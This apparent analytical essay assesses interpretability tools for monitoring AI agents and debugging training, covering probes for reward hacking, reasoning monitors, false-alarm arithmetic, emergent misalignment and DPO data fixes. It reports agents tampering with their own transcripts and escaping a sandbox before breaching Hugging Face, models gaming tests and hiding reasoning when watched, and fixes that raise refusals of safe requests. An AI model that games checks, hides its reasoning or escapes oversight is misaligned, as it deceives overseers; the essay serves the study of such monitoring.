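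The researchers looked for an internal signal by using the difference of means on simple synthetic code to find a direction for cheating. A pair of examples might be a program that sorts any list and a program that just returns the three sorted lists that the tests expect. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls this sort of probe "the dumbest possible technique", and building one doesn't require knowing how a model decides to cheat.

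A direction made this way could easily track something superficial, such as unusually short programs. The researchers therefore searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described an AI system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by using a faint pattern to hide the information it would need later. These passages are English prose, so the direction can't be responding only to a quirk of the synthetic programs. It seems to track something like the idea of gaming a measure.

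The same passages also suggest a source of false alarms, since they discuss cheating by people other than their writers. An agent checking a colleague's tests for loopholes, or summarising a report on exam fraud, might activate the same direction without cheating. The strongest examples are also a poor guide to weaker activations, and an alarm threshold may have to be low enough to include many of those. Anthropic's bridge feature, for instance, also activated more weakly on other landmarks.

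On the grading scale used earlier, this check is evidence of a correlated signal. Goodfire's November work, which used a direction associated with cheating to penalise models during training, comes closer to a causal test.

### Probes against a judge that reads the reasoning

An obvious alternative to these monitors is an LLM judge that reads the agent's written reasoning as it works. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI made a good case for this in 2025, using GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking in coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, and that the judge didn't have to be as capable as the model it monitored.

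Reading an agent's reasoning works only as long as the reasoning is honest. Booth compares the reasoning to a maths student's scrap paper and notes that models can be selective about what they put there when they suspect that someone is watching. Agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks on which language-model judges and human reviewers often did no better than chance, even after researchers optimised the judges' prompts. But the researchers picked those tasks because reading the reasoning fails on them, so we can't infer from them how often it fails in ordinary work.

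Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that reasoning judges had missed, and that they worked well beyond the examples used to build them. If this holds up, it is the best reason to buy the probes, because they would give customers protection that more spending on judges could not. The claim is hard to test because when a probe flags a run and a judge doesn't, someone has to establish which is right, and a second language model reading the same transcript may miss the same things the judge did.

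Critics have asked whether probes on agents detect anything that isn't already in the text. *Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough* discusses internal signals that predicted risky actions, including features for password changes and access permissions. It does not establish whether such probes catch failures that other monitors miss, or whether they partly recover evidence from the text. For example, if an agent has just read a file full of passwords, a probe may be responding to the file.

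*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment that trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic, with a deliberate bug in the program that checked the answers. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model had learned only obvious cheats. Kimi K3 is more than 5,000 times as large and can presumably cheat in ways that a string search won't find. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about K3, but it is still a reason to try a string search first.

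Some people in the industry would monitor agents without examining their internals. Inc. Russia reports that Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, regards written reasoning as the most reliable sign of trouble. Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity, since an agent that contacts a server it shouldn't will leave a record regardless of its reasoning. A network log wouldn't help with an agent that quietly rewrites a test on its own machine, though a record of changed files might.

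Speed matters too, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads a report. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This shows that a monitor can be useful without reacting within seconds, though not what probes could do alone, because OpenAI's system combines them with reviewer models.

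### What the prices count

Press reports give two sets of figures for the monitors, both apparently from Goodfire. In the first, the probes cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and $200,000 for two external monitors, and the detection rate is 93% with 5.5% false positives. In the second, which covers 1,500 sessions, the probes cost $51, compared with $233 for an external monitor, and the detection rate is 94% with 8.7% false positives. An exchange is presumably one message and the model's reply, while a session is an agent's whole job and can include many exchanges.

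| What is monitored | Probes, each | External monitor, each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, cheaper external monitor | 0.0185 cents | 0.54 cents | 29-fold |
| Exchange, dearer external monitor | 0.0185 cents | 20 cents | 1,081-fold |
| Session | 3.4 cents | 15.5 cents | 4.6-fold |

The difference in units doesn't explain the gap between these savings. At the probes' price per exchange, 3.4 cents would pay for a session of 184 exchanges. At the cheaper external monitor's price, 15.5 cents would pay for only 29, and at the more expensive one's price it wouldn't pay for even one. No session length fits all the figures, so the reports must be comparing different systems or different kinds of work.

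The $51 may cover more than probes. If a nearly free probe sent 22% of the sessions to the $233 monitor, the total would be about $51. This is a guess, but a buyer should ask about it, because a probe combined with a monitor is a very different product from a probe alone.

The $200,000 figure is easier to understand if the external monitor rereads the whole conversation after every exchange. Suppose a session has 50 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. Reading it once means reading 100,000 tokens. Rereading everything each time means reading

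2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives K3's price as $3 per million input tokens. At that price, a judge would cost 30 cents to read the session once and $7.65 to reread it constantly, or about 15 cents per exchange, not far from 20 cents. A probe avoids the rereading because the agent's activations at each new token already depend on the earlier conversation. But a customer could also avoid most of this cost by having the judge read each session once, or by using a service that charges less for text it has already processed.

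As with Rakuten's filter, the largest saving is measured against an option nobody would buy. Baseten handles more than a billion model calls a day, according to SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026). If each call were one exchange, monitoring all of them would cost $185,000 a day with the probes, $5.4 million with the cheaper external monitor and $200 million with the more expensive one. The last figure comes to $73 billion a year, more than Baseten's customers would ever spend on monitoring.

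The session figures allow a more realistic comparison. The Decoder puts the average cost of a K3 task at about 94 cents. If a session is roughly the same size, the probes add 4% to the customer's bill and the external monitor adds 17%. Both seem affordable for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but the probes may be easier to justify for an agent that tidies spreadsheets. It isn't clear whether these figures are the prices Baseten's customers would pay or only the cost of the computation.

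### One malicious session in a thousand

A detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5% sound good, but neither is the chance that a flagged session is really malicious. That chance depends on how common malicious sessions are. If their share is b, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = db / (db + f(1 − b))

If one session in 1,000 is malicious, a million sessions include 1,000 malicious ones, and the monitor catches 930 of them. It also flags 5.5% of the other 999,000, producing 54,945 false alarms. About 1.7% of its 55,875 flags are therefore correct.

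| Share of sessions that are bad | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 14.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 93,000 | 49,500 | 65.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94.4% |

With the other reported rates, 94% and 8.7%, the share at one in 1,000 falls to 1.1%.

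The bottom row is close to the conditions in Goodfire's paper, where at least half of the runs involved reward hacking. A developer training an agent on flawed tasks could trust most of the flags and use them to find the tasks that need fixing, which is one of the uses Goodfire suggests. But a bank watching for the rare agent that tries to steal data is in the second row or higher, and nearly all its flags would be wrong.

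The tests must also have included a much higher share of malicious sessions than the bank would see. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, a random sample of 1,500 would include only one or two, too few to measure a detection rate of 94%. Adding more of them is a sensible way to test a detector, but the customer has to redo the arithmetic with its own rate of malicious sessions.

It also matters whether the 5.5% applies to sessions or to single exchanges. If it applies to exchanges and mistakes are independent, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68% of harmless 20-exchange sessions. Mistakes within a session tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still much higher than 5.5%.

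So a customer with rare problems needs a second reviewer, as the labs that screen for misuse do. If a language model reread the 55,875 flagged sessions, recognised 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless ones, it would pass on 837 malicious sessions and 2,747 harmless ones. About 23% of the remaining flags would be right. At five minutes each, a person would need roughly 300 hours to review them, compared with more than 4,600 hours for the original flags.

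This example optimistically assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's. A session full of passwords may look suspicious to both a probe and a language model. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than using either alone, so their mistakes overlap only partly. Their probes could also miss things that a reviewer would never get to correct, because jokes about a serious subject lowered the score, as did putting the serious part inside harmless material.

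Reviewing flagged sessions also reduces the saving. If the $51 figure is for probes alone, screening a million sessions would cost $34,000. At an 8.7% false-positive rate, sending the flagged sessions to the $233 monitor would add about $13,600. Running that monitor on every session would cost about $155,000, so the combined system would be 3.3 times cheaper, compared with 4.6 times for probes alone. Paying people to check what remains could easily cost more than either.

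Automatic blocking looks like a poor choice at these rates, because the monitor would interrupt about 59 harmless sessions for every malicious one it stopped. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also catch fewer malicious sessions. If one in 1,000 sessions is malicious and detection stays at 93%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

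### Replication and customers

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the partnership seems to have replicated the detection rates or the costs. Replication is easier than usual because GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 have open weights, so other researchers can download them and build their own probes. They would still need the same test sessions and labels for a fair comparison. Base Labs' *A note from the lab* promises to "publish without exception", so Baseten may eventually release its own results, but these wouldn't be independent because Baseten sells the monitors.

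Replication on the original models would also not show whether the probes work for the many Baseten customers who use modified versions. SVDaily reports that leading application companies now spend 30% to 50% of their model budgets on custom and further-trained models. Such training changes the activations, so a probe built for the original K3 might do worse on a customer's version. Kramár and colleagues found Google's probes fragile on unfamiliar inputs even when the model stayed the same. Each customer would want a test on its own model and traffic, and someone would have to pay for the labelled examples.

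Interpreting the model's neurons directly might reduce that expense. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without training examples. These neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A customer with an unusual concern and no examples could start with neurons and switch to a probe after collecting enough cases.

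The monitors seem to have no publicly named paying customers. Cursor, Mercor and OpenEvidence pay Baseten for hosting, but that doesn't show that they want monitors. When Baseten announced the Microsoft arrangement, five weeks after the monitors went on sale, it listed controls over where data is processed and which models employees can use, but didn't mention Goodfire.

Inc. Russia counts 106 companies that monitor AI agents and are funded by the startup investor Y Combinator. It also reports that Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Many monitoring products read text, tool calls or logs, so they also work with closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Goodfire's probes don't work with closed models, which leaves the company a smaller market. It still has to persuade customers in that market that the probes catch enough extra cheating to justify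 the false alarms.

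## Finding why a training run went wrong

A monitor can detect that an agent is cheating, but not what in its training led it to cheat. To keep the behaviour out of the next model, someone has to find the cause in the training data, the reward or the software, and check that removing it stops the behaviour. Developers were doing this long before they had interpretability tools, and two failures from 2025 show how much they can learn with ordinary methods.

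### Two failures diagnosed without interpretability

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

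In August 2025 users complained that Claude was getting worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Anthropic published in September, attributed the problem to three bugs in the systems that ran the model, not to its training. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third, in a compiler, occasionally made the software discard the most probable next token. Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

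Interpretability would have added very little here. The model's weights were fine, so no feature or training example could explain the Thai characters, and the compiler bug occurred after the model had computed its activations. Running the same prompt on different hardware and comparing the numbers was the useful check, and it doesn't require knowing what the numbers mean.

The sycophancy failure is a better candidate, because it came from what the training rewarded. But an ordinary sycophancy test would probably have caught it, and such a test is easy to write once someone thinks of it. Internal tools are more valuable for behaviours that nobody thought to test, or for known behaviours whose cause is hard to find.

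### Why a little bad data spreads

Emergent misalignment is an example of a training problem whose cause is hard to find. Early in 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The training data contained nothing resembling those answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, investigated why training a model to write bad code also made it give bad advice on other subjects. The researchers ran the same prompts through the model before and after this training, used an SAE to see which features had become more active, and steered with those features one at a time. The feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly was one that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters,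 so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned model behave better. Apparently the model had learned to write bad code partly by acting like a character who would also give bad advice on other subjects.

This is a causal signal, and it had two practical uses. In some experiments the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the ordinary misalignment test still found nothing. It also helps explain why the damage was easy to undo. Training the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to zero. But the repair didn't use the feature, and a developer who simply suspected the data could have tried it.

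Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trait that the developer names, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A language model writes instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, and the difference of means between the resulting activations gives a direction v. To check a training set before using it, the developer computes

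score = average of (a − a₀) · v

where a is the model's activation on the training answer and a₀ is its activation on the answer it would have given anyway. The subtraction matters because a question about a massacre may push activations towards "evil" whatever the answer is. If the training answer projects to 3.0 and the model's own answer to 2.8, this example will teach the model very little evil.

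The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions, the more strongly the model then showed the trait (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). In real chat data, the score also flagged examples that an LLM judge had passed, such as some requests for romantic roleplay that scored high on sycophancy. But developers can only use this method for traits that someone has thought to name.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

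Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, tries to remove that limitation. It deals with preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's, and β is a constant. The model learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including things nobody meant to teach.

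The main test case was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of answers that the non-profit institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 publishes the individual answers, the model at intermediate stages and the training recipe. Goodfire could therefore change one part of the process, retrain and compare the result with the official model, which an outsider couldn't do with GPT or Claude.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the method in full. In the version that starts from the answers, it goes as follows:

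1. The model reads both answers in every pair before any DPO, and an SAE with about 65,000 features records which features are active. The researchers group features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.
2. For each pair and each cluster, they count the features that appear only in the chosen answer, subtract those that appear only in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the cluster.
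3. They sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring which answer was chosen, and compare each group's average score with the average everywhere else.
4. They discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data, and rank the rest.

Suppose a cluster has ten features for refusing a request. In one pair, five of them appear only in the rejected answer and none appear only in the chosen one, so the pair scores −0.5. If pairs with prompts about crime fiction average −0.30 and the other pairs average 0.05, the difference is −0.35, so DPO should make the model refuse requests for crime fiction less often.

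The score is an average over pairs, so the developer can trace the prediction to single examples without further mathematics, by reading the pairs in the group that contribute most. Goodfire has put the Dolci results in an online viewer where anyone can do this.

### How good the predictions were

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo's data and comparing its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes in feature clusters accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from types of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

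An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures how well SAE features were predicted, and customers care about the model's behaviour. The same SAE measured both the prediction and the result, so anything it fails to represent is missing from both. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions will probably be less accurate for a company whose users ask different questions.

The behaviours that the method turned up are more persuasive. Dolci contains many pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, often because the request is dressed up as fiction. Before DPO, the model refused to explain how a character in a thriller might make a Glock pistol fully automatic. After DPO it tried to help. The method also found that Dolci taught the model to:

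- offer links to resources on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented
- praise people who ask nonsensical questions about physics
- recognise which public benchmark a question came from
- write fan fiction in which a character breaks wind in a pond and kills the fish

Ordinary testing might have found the first problem, since safety benchmarks already existed, but nobody would have thought to write a test for the fish problem. In the physics case, Goodfire had expected DPO to increase sycophancy in general, but its standard sycophancy tests showed almost no change because the increase was confined to a kind of question they didn't include.

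As a further check, the researchers planted a problem by rewriting about 5% of the training data so that the answers kept mentioning goblins. The trained model then mentioned them in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. Several fixes removed most of the mentions. This is good evidence that the fixes work, but weaker evidence that the method can discover a problem, because the researchers built their goblin direction from labelled examples after deciding what to look for.

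### Repairing the safeguards

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of DPO without losing safeguards. They computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, using the difference of means, and scored every answer in the dataset along it. One method, filtering, dropped the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. Another, reward shaping, kept every pair but adjusted each pair's effect on training according to the refusal scores.

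| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Safe requests refused | 11.2% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| | Capability | 40.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Safe requests refused | 10.4% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 19.6% |
| | Capability | 54.1% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
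| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Safe requests refused | 10.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| | Capability | 58.8% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Safe requests refused | 11.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| | Capability | 50.7% | 62.3% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

(Capability is the average score on 17 tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Tulu 3 used a different preference dataset. For the two smallest models, the figures are the best of several settings.)

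Neither fix reduced capability much. The largest loss compared with ordinary DPO was one percentage point, and some scores went up. The bigger drawback was that reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful answers, made three of the four models refuse more safe requests than they had before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping because it can strengthen a behaviour as well as protect it. A company that runs a customer service bot might well prefer filtering, which left every model at least slightly better on all three measures than it had been before DPO.

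The SAE helped find this problem but was not used to fix it. The refusal direction came from labelled prompts, as an ordinary probe's would, so a developer who already knew that the safeguards had weakened could have found the direction without the SAE.

### Why filtering and reward shaping are alike

Balsam called the two fixes "two sides of the same mountain" on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026. The theory behind this starts from what preference training is trying to reach. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and r(y) is its reward, the ideal trained model has

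π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose compliance with harmful requests accidentally adds 1 to the reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies by e² ≈ 7.4 the odds of a compliant answer over a refusal with otherwise equal reward. Reward shaping removes this factor by subtracting the 1, and filtering removes it by dropping the pairs from which the model would have learned the extra reward.

The loss for a single pair shows both the similarity and the difference. Reward shaping changes it to

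loss = −ln σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, in standard deviations from the mean. The pair's pull on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)). At the start of training Δ is zero, so without shaping every pair has a pull of 0.5. With λ = −2, the value used for the two largest models, two opposite kinds of pair come out like this:

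| Pair | s⁺ | s⁻ | Added term | Pull on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer complies, rejected answer refuses | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Chosen answer refuses, rejected answer complies | 1 | −1 | −4 | 0.982 |

Reward shaping cuts the bad pair's influence by more than 96%, which is nearly the same as deleting it. It also almost doubles the good pair's influence, which filtering can't do. This probably explains why reward shaping reduced harmful answers more than filtering did, and why it made the models refuse more safe requests.

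Both fixes can also change behaviors they weren't meant to change. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold type, the model often used fewer emojis and tables as well, because the detectors were picking up a general chatty style. SAE features were more selective than ordinary probes, though they removed less of the formatting. This is one of the few results in the study where an SAE gave a better repair in any respect.

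### Narrow problems were hard to fix

The stranger behaviours mostly survived. Bhalla and colleagues tried one or more fixes on each of them in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best fix | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, in 100 answers | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Benchmark recognised | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
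| Fish fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

The researchers deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, which reduced the number of invented links. This was the only statistically significant reduction, and there were still more than nine times as many invented links as before DPO.

They blame the overlap between concepts. Flattery about physics is part of flattery in general, and this model was already fairly sycophantic before DPO, so there was little separate signal for a fix to remove. The fan fiction also appeared in a larger cluster of data from the previous training stage, where the model learned to imitate example answers. If DPO made the model more likely to write fan fiction of any kind, it would also bring back the fish stories.

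The same technique worked well for adding a trait that the data represented clearly. When the researchers rewarded a poetic tone in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, the model gained 40 points on a chess-style rating of its stories and poems, without losing capability elsewhere. Reward shaping may therefore be more useful to a company that wants a distinctive writing style than to one trying to remove an obscure fault.

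Goodfire now wants to rewrite faulty examples instead of deleting them, and is building the method into Silico. Balsam said the company had replicated the work on models as large as Kimi K3 and extended it towards reinforcement learning. A separate study of how Olmo's values change during training, *where do llm values come from*, praises Goodfire's work as a good example of predicting the effects of post-training, but does not replicate the 0.9 figure.

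### Whether a language model could read the data instead

A developer could also have a language model read the pairs and list what they seem to teach. Goodfire argues that this gives a guess about what the model being trained will learn, whereas its own method measures it. This is plausible, but the experiments that compare the two approaches directly give mixed results.

Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, reports the comparison most favourable to internal methods. After DPO, Olmo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference between the activations for compliant and refusing answers, and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely they matched the resulting direction. They removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model.

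Removing the pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by an LLM judge or a gradient-based method. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the same number of top-ranked pairs reduced them by 78%, though the model got slightly worse at mathematics. The probe also showed that some of the 20 models that had written the training answers were worse than others, and dropping the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84%. But when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, the judge and the gradient-based method did better than the probe.

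Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts and took answers from two versions of the model, with and without the formatting instruction. A language model scored 100 answers per prompt for each combination, or 3.2 million in total. If scoring one answer costs half as much as judging a pair, the scoring alone would have cost about $2,100, more than four times as much as ranking the data with the judge. They kept only 150 of the prompts, so a cheaper search might have worked, but the tenfold saving applies only to a developer who already has the probe.

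The judge may also have been asked the wrong question. It rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, which isn't quite the same as whether the model complied with a request it should have refused. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the paper version, explains that every test required a full rerun of DPO, so the comparison covers only one behaviour.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports the opposite ranking, from a test where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment.

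| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Risky financial advice is easy to recognise from the text, which suits a judge. The probe came second and cost much less. But retraining cost more than any of the methods, so a developer who is going to retrain anyway has little reason to save money on choosing the data.

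Rosser and Lee's larger experiment counts against all of these methods. They used an inexpensive imitation of an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training, in which the model learns from example answers, and tried to remove seven behaviours. Except for refusals, deleting the most suspicious 10% of the examples was generally no better than deleting 10% at random. The model kept telling people that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like that phrase. Even removing all bold type from the training data didn't make the model use less of it.

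Their explanation resembles OpenAI's account of the toxic persona. The model may already have learned an assistant character that uses bold type and validates feelings, and almost any chat data then brings out the whole character. When they trained the model only on coding problems, most of the same behaviours appeared. If this explanation is right, many behaviours can't be traced to a small set of training examples, whether the search uses activations or a language model.

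Refusal is the exception in both studies, so Goodfire got its best result on the behaviour that filtering handles best. The two studies used different stages of training, which probably matters because a bad pair in DPO directly contrasts compliance with refusal, while an example answer only shows the model one way to reply.

Sometimes a model's output probabilities predict the effects of training better than its internals do. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tried to predict which individual answers DPO would change. The original model's log-probabilities had an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.636 for an internal direction, and combining the two was hardly better than using the log-probabilities alone. This makes sense, since DPO most easily flips an answer when the model was already close to giving the other one.

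For a failure like OpenAI's, it makes sense to write a sycophancy test first, then have a language model read a sample of the highly rated answers, and look at features after that. Looking at features might have revealed that the thumbs-up reward favoured praise before anyone trained on it. Features are particularly useful for surveying hundreds of thousands of pairs for problems that nobody has identified, and Goodfire's fish example is the best evidence of this so far.

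### Repairs that skip the training data

Sometimes a developer would rather repair the finished model than train it again. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam described a reinforcement-learning run that had collapsed, and the model began every answer with the same token. A Silico user edited the weights and restored the variety without repeating the run. Such a repair could save a lot of money on a large run, but the story is an anecdote from the seller, with no figures for how the edit affected the model's other abilities.

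The drink-driving mistake that a Goodfire researcher corrected by turning up one neuron suggests how editing a model's weights could make such a fix permanent. The question that produced the mistake came from WeirdChat, a collection of reliably strange answers assembled by the research organisation Transluce. If a neuron always needs to be, say, twice as strong, the developer can double the weights that carry its output to the rest of the model. This has the same effect as doubling its activity on every run, without the need to keep steering it. But it also doubles the neuron's effect on every other subject where it is active, so the developer needs to test far more than questions about drinking.

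In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that an AI model had carried out a repair like this by itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of space. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of Qwen's roughly 800 million parameters, without any gradient-based training.

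| Test of the small model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hit the length limit (MATH-500) | 93% | 33.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21% | 62.3% |

Before the edit, only 7% of the answers to the competition problems finished, so the model could hardly have scored much above 7.9%. Afterwards about 67% finished, and if all the unfinished ones were wrong, the model got about 72% of the finished ones right. Astra therefore only had to stop the model from repeating itself, and didn't need to teach it any mathematics. When the researchers tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself, they got no significant improvement, because its ordinary algebra mistakes had no single cause to correct.

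The edit avoided retraining, but Inc. Russia reports that the successful session still took about 20.3 hours, during which Astra tested its ideas on mathematics problems. A developer with this fault would first try a repetition penalty, a standard setting that makes recently used tokens less likely and takes almost no computation. The edit would be worth the effort if it worked better than that penalty or did less harm to other answers.

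Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that the repaired models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who wasn't involved, as saying that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same. But the method doesn't have to be original to help an engineer with a broken model. If Astra can find a local fault in a day, the scarce skill needed for this kind of debugging becomes much easier to get, at least for faults as local as this one.

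## Silico, research contracts and the OpenAI agreement: who pays for debugging

A company that lacks the skill to debug its own model can subscribe to Goodfire's Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, or pay Goodfire's researchers to work on the model with it. Goodfire announced Silico in April 2026 and was selling it more widely by August. In November, it agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI. Investors have put more than $200 million into Goodfire, but the company hasn't published its revenue, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable outside estimate.

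### What a Silico subscriber gets

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page from before Silico's wider launch, lists the company's interpretability methods, an agent that runs experiments with them, and a shared workspace on Goodfire's infrastructure. A customer might ask whether a medical model bases its predictions on real biology or on an accident of the dataset. Silico can also look for general problems in a model, such as undertraining, before they show up in test scores.

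The agent can work on a broad question for a day or two without help. It suggests explanations, tests them and reports its findings with the code so that the customer can check them. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam compared the customer to a professor with a hundred graduate students. Customers can also publish their projects for other people to copy and continue.

Silico costs $1,000 per seat per month. This buys credits, refreshed weekly, that the customer can spend on the agent's tokens or GPU time. In August, Balsam said the credits were enough for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and he hoped to double that within a month or two. At five to ten a week, each experiment costs about $23 to $46.

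That is very cheap for research, but it can't cover much computing. If an experiment on a very large model needed 20 GPUs at $3 an hour each, it would cost $60 an hour, and $1,000 would last less than 17 hours even if the agent's tokens were free. Goodfire charges nothing for computing if customers connect their own GPUs. For a company repairing a trillion-parameter model, the subscription would probably be a small part of the total cost.

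Even many subscribers might bring Goodfire little profit. Balsam said the company was "not currently making significant money at this price". Long experiments use a lot of tokens, and in August Silico's agents ran only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of each subscription presumably went to them. Goodfire was also offering new subscribers half price for two months, and grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Balsam hoped to lower the price as the agents came to need fewer tokens for the same work.

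### Whether the agent can replace a researcher

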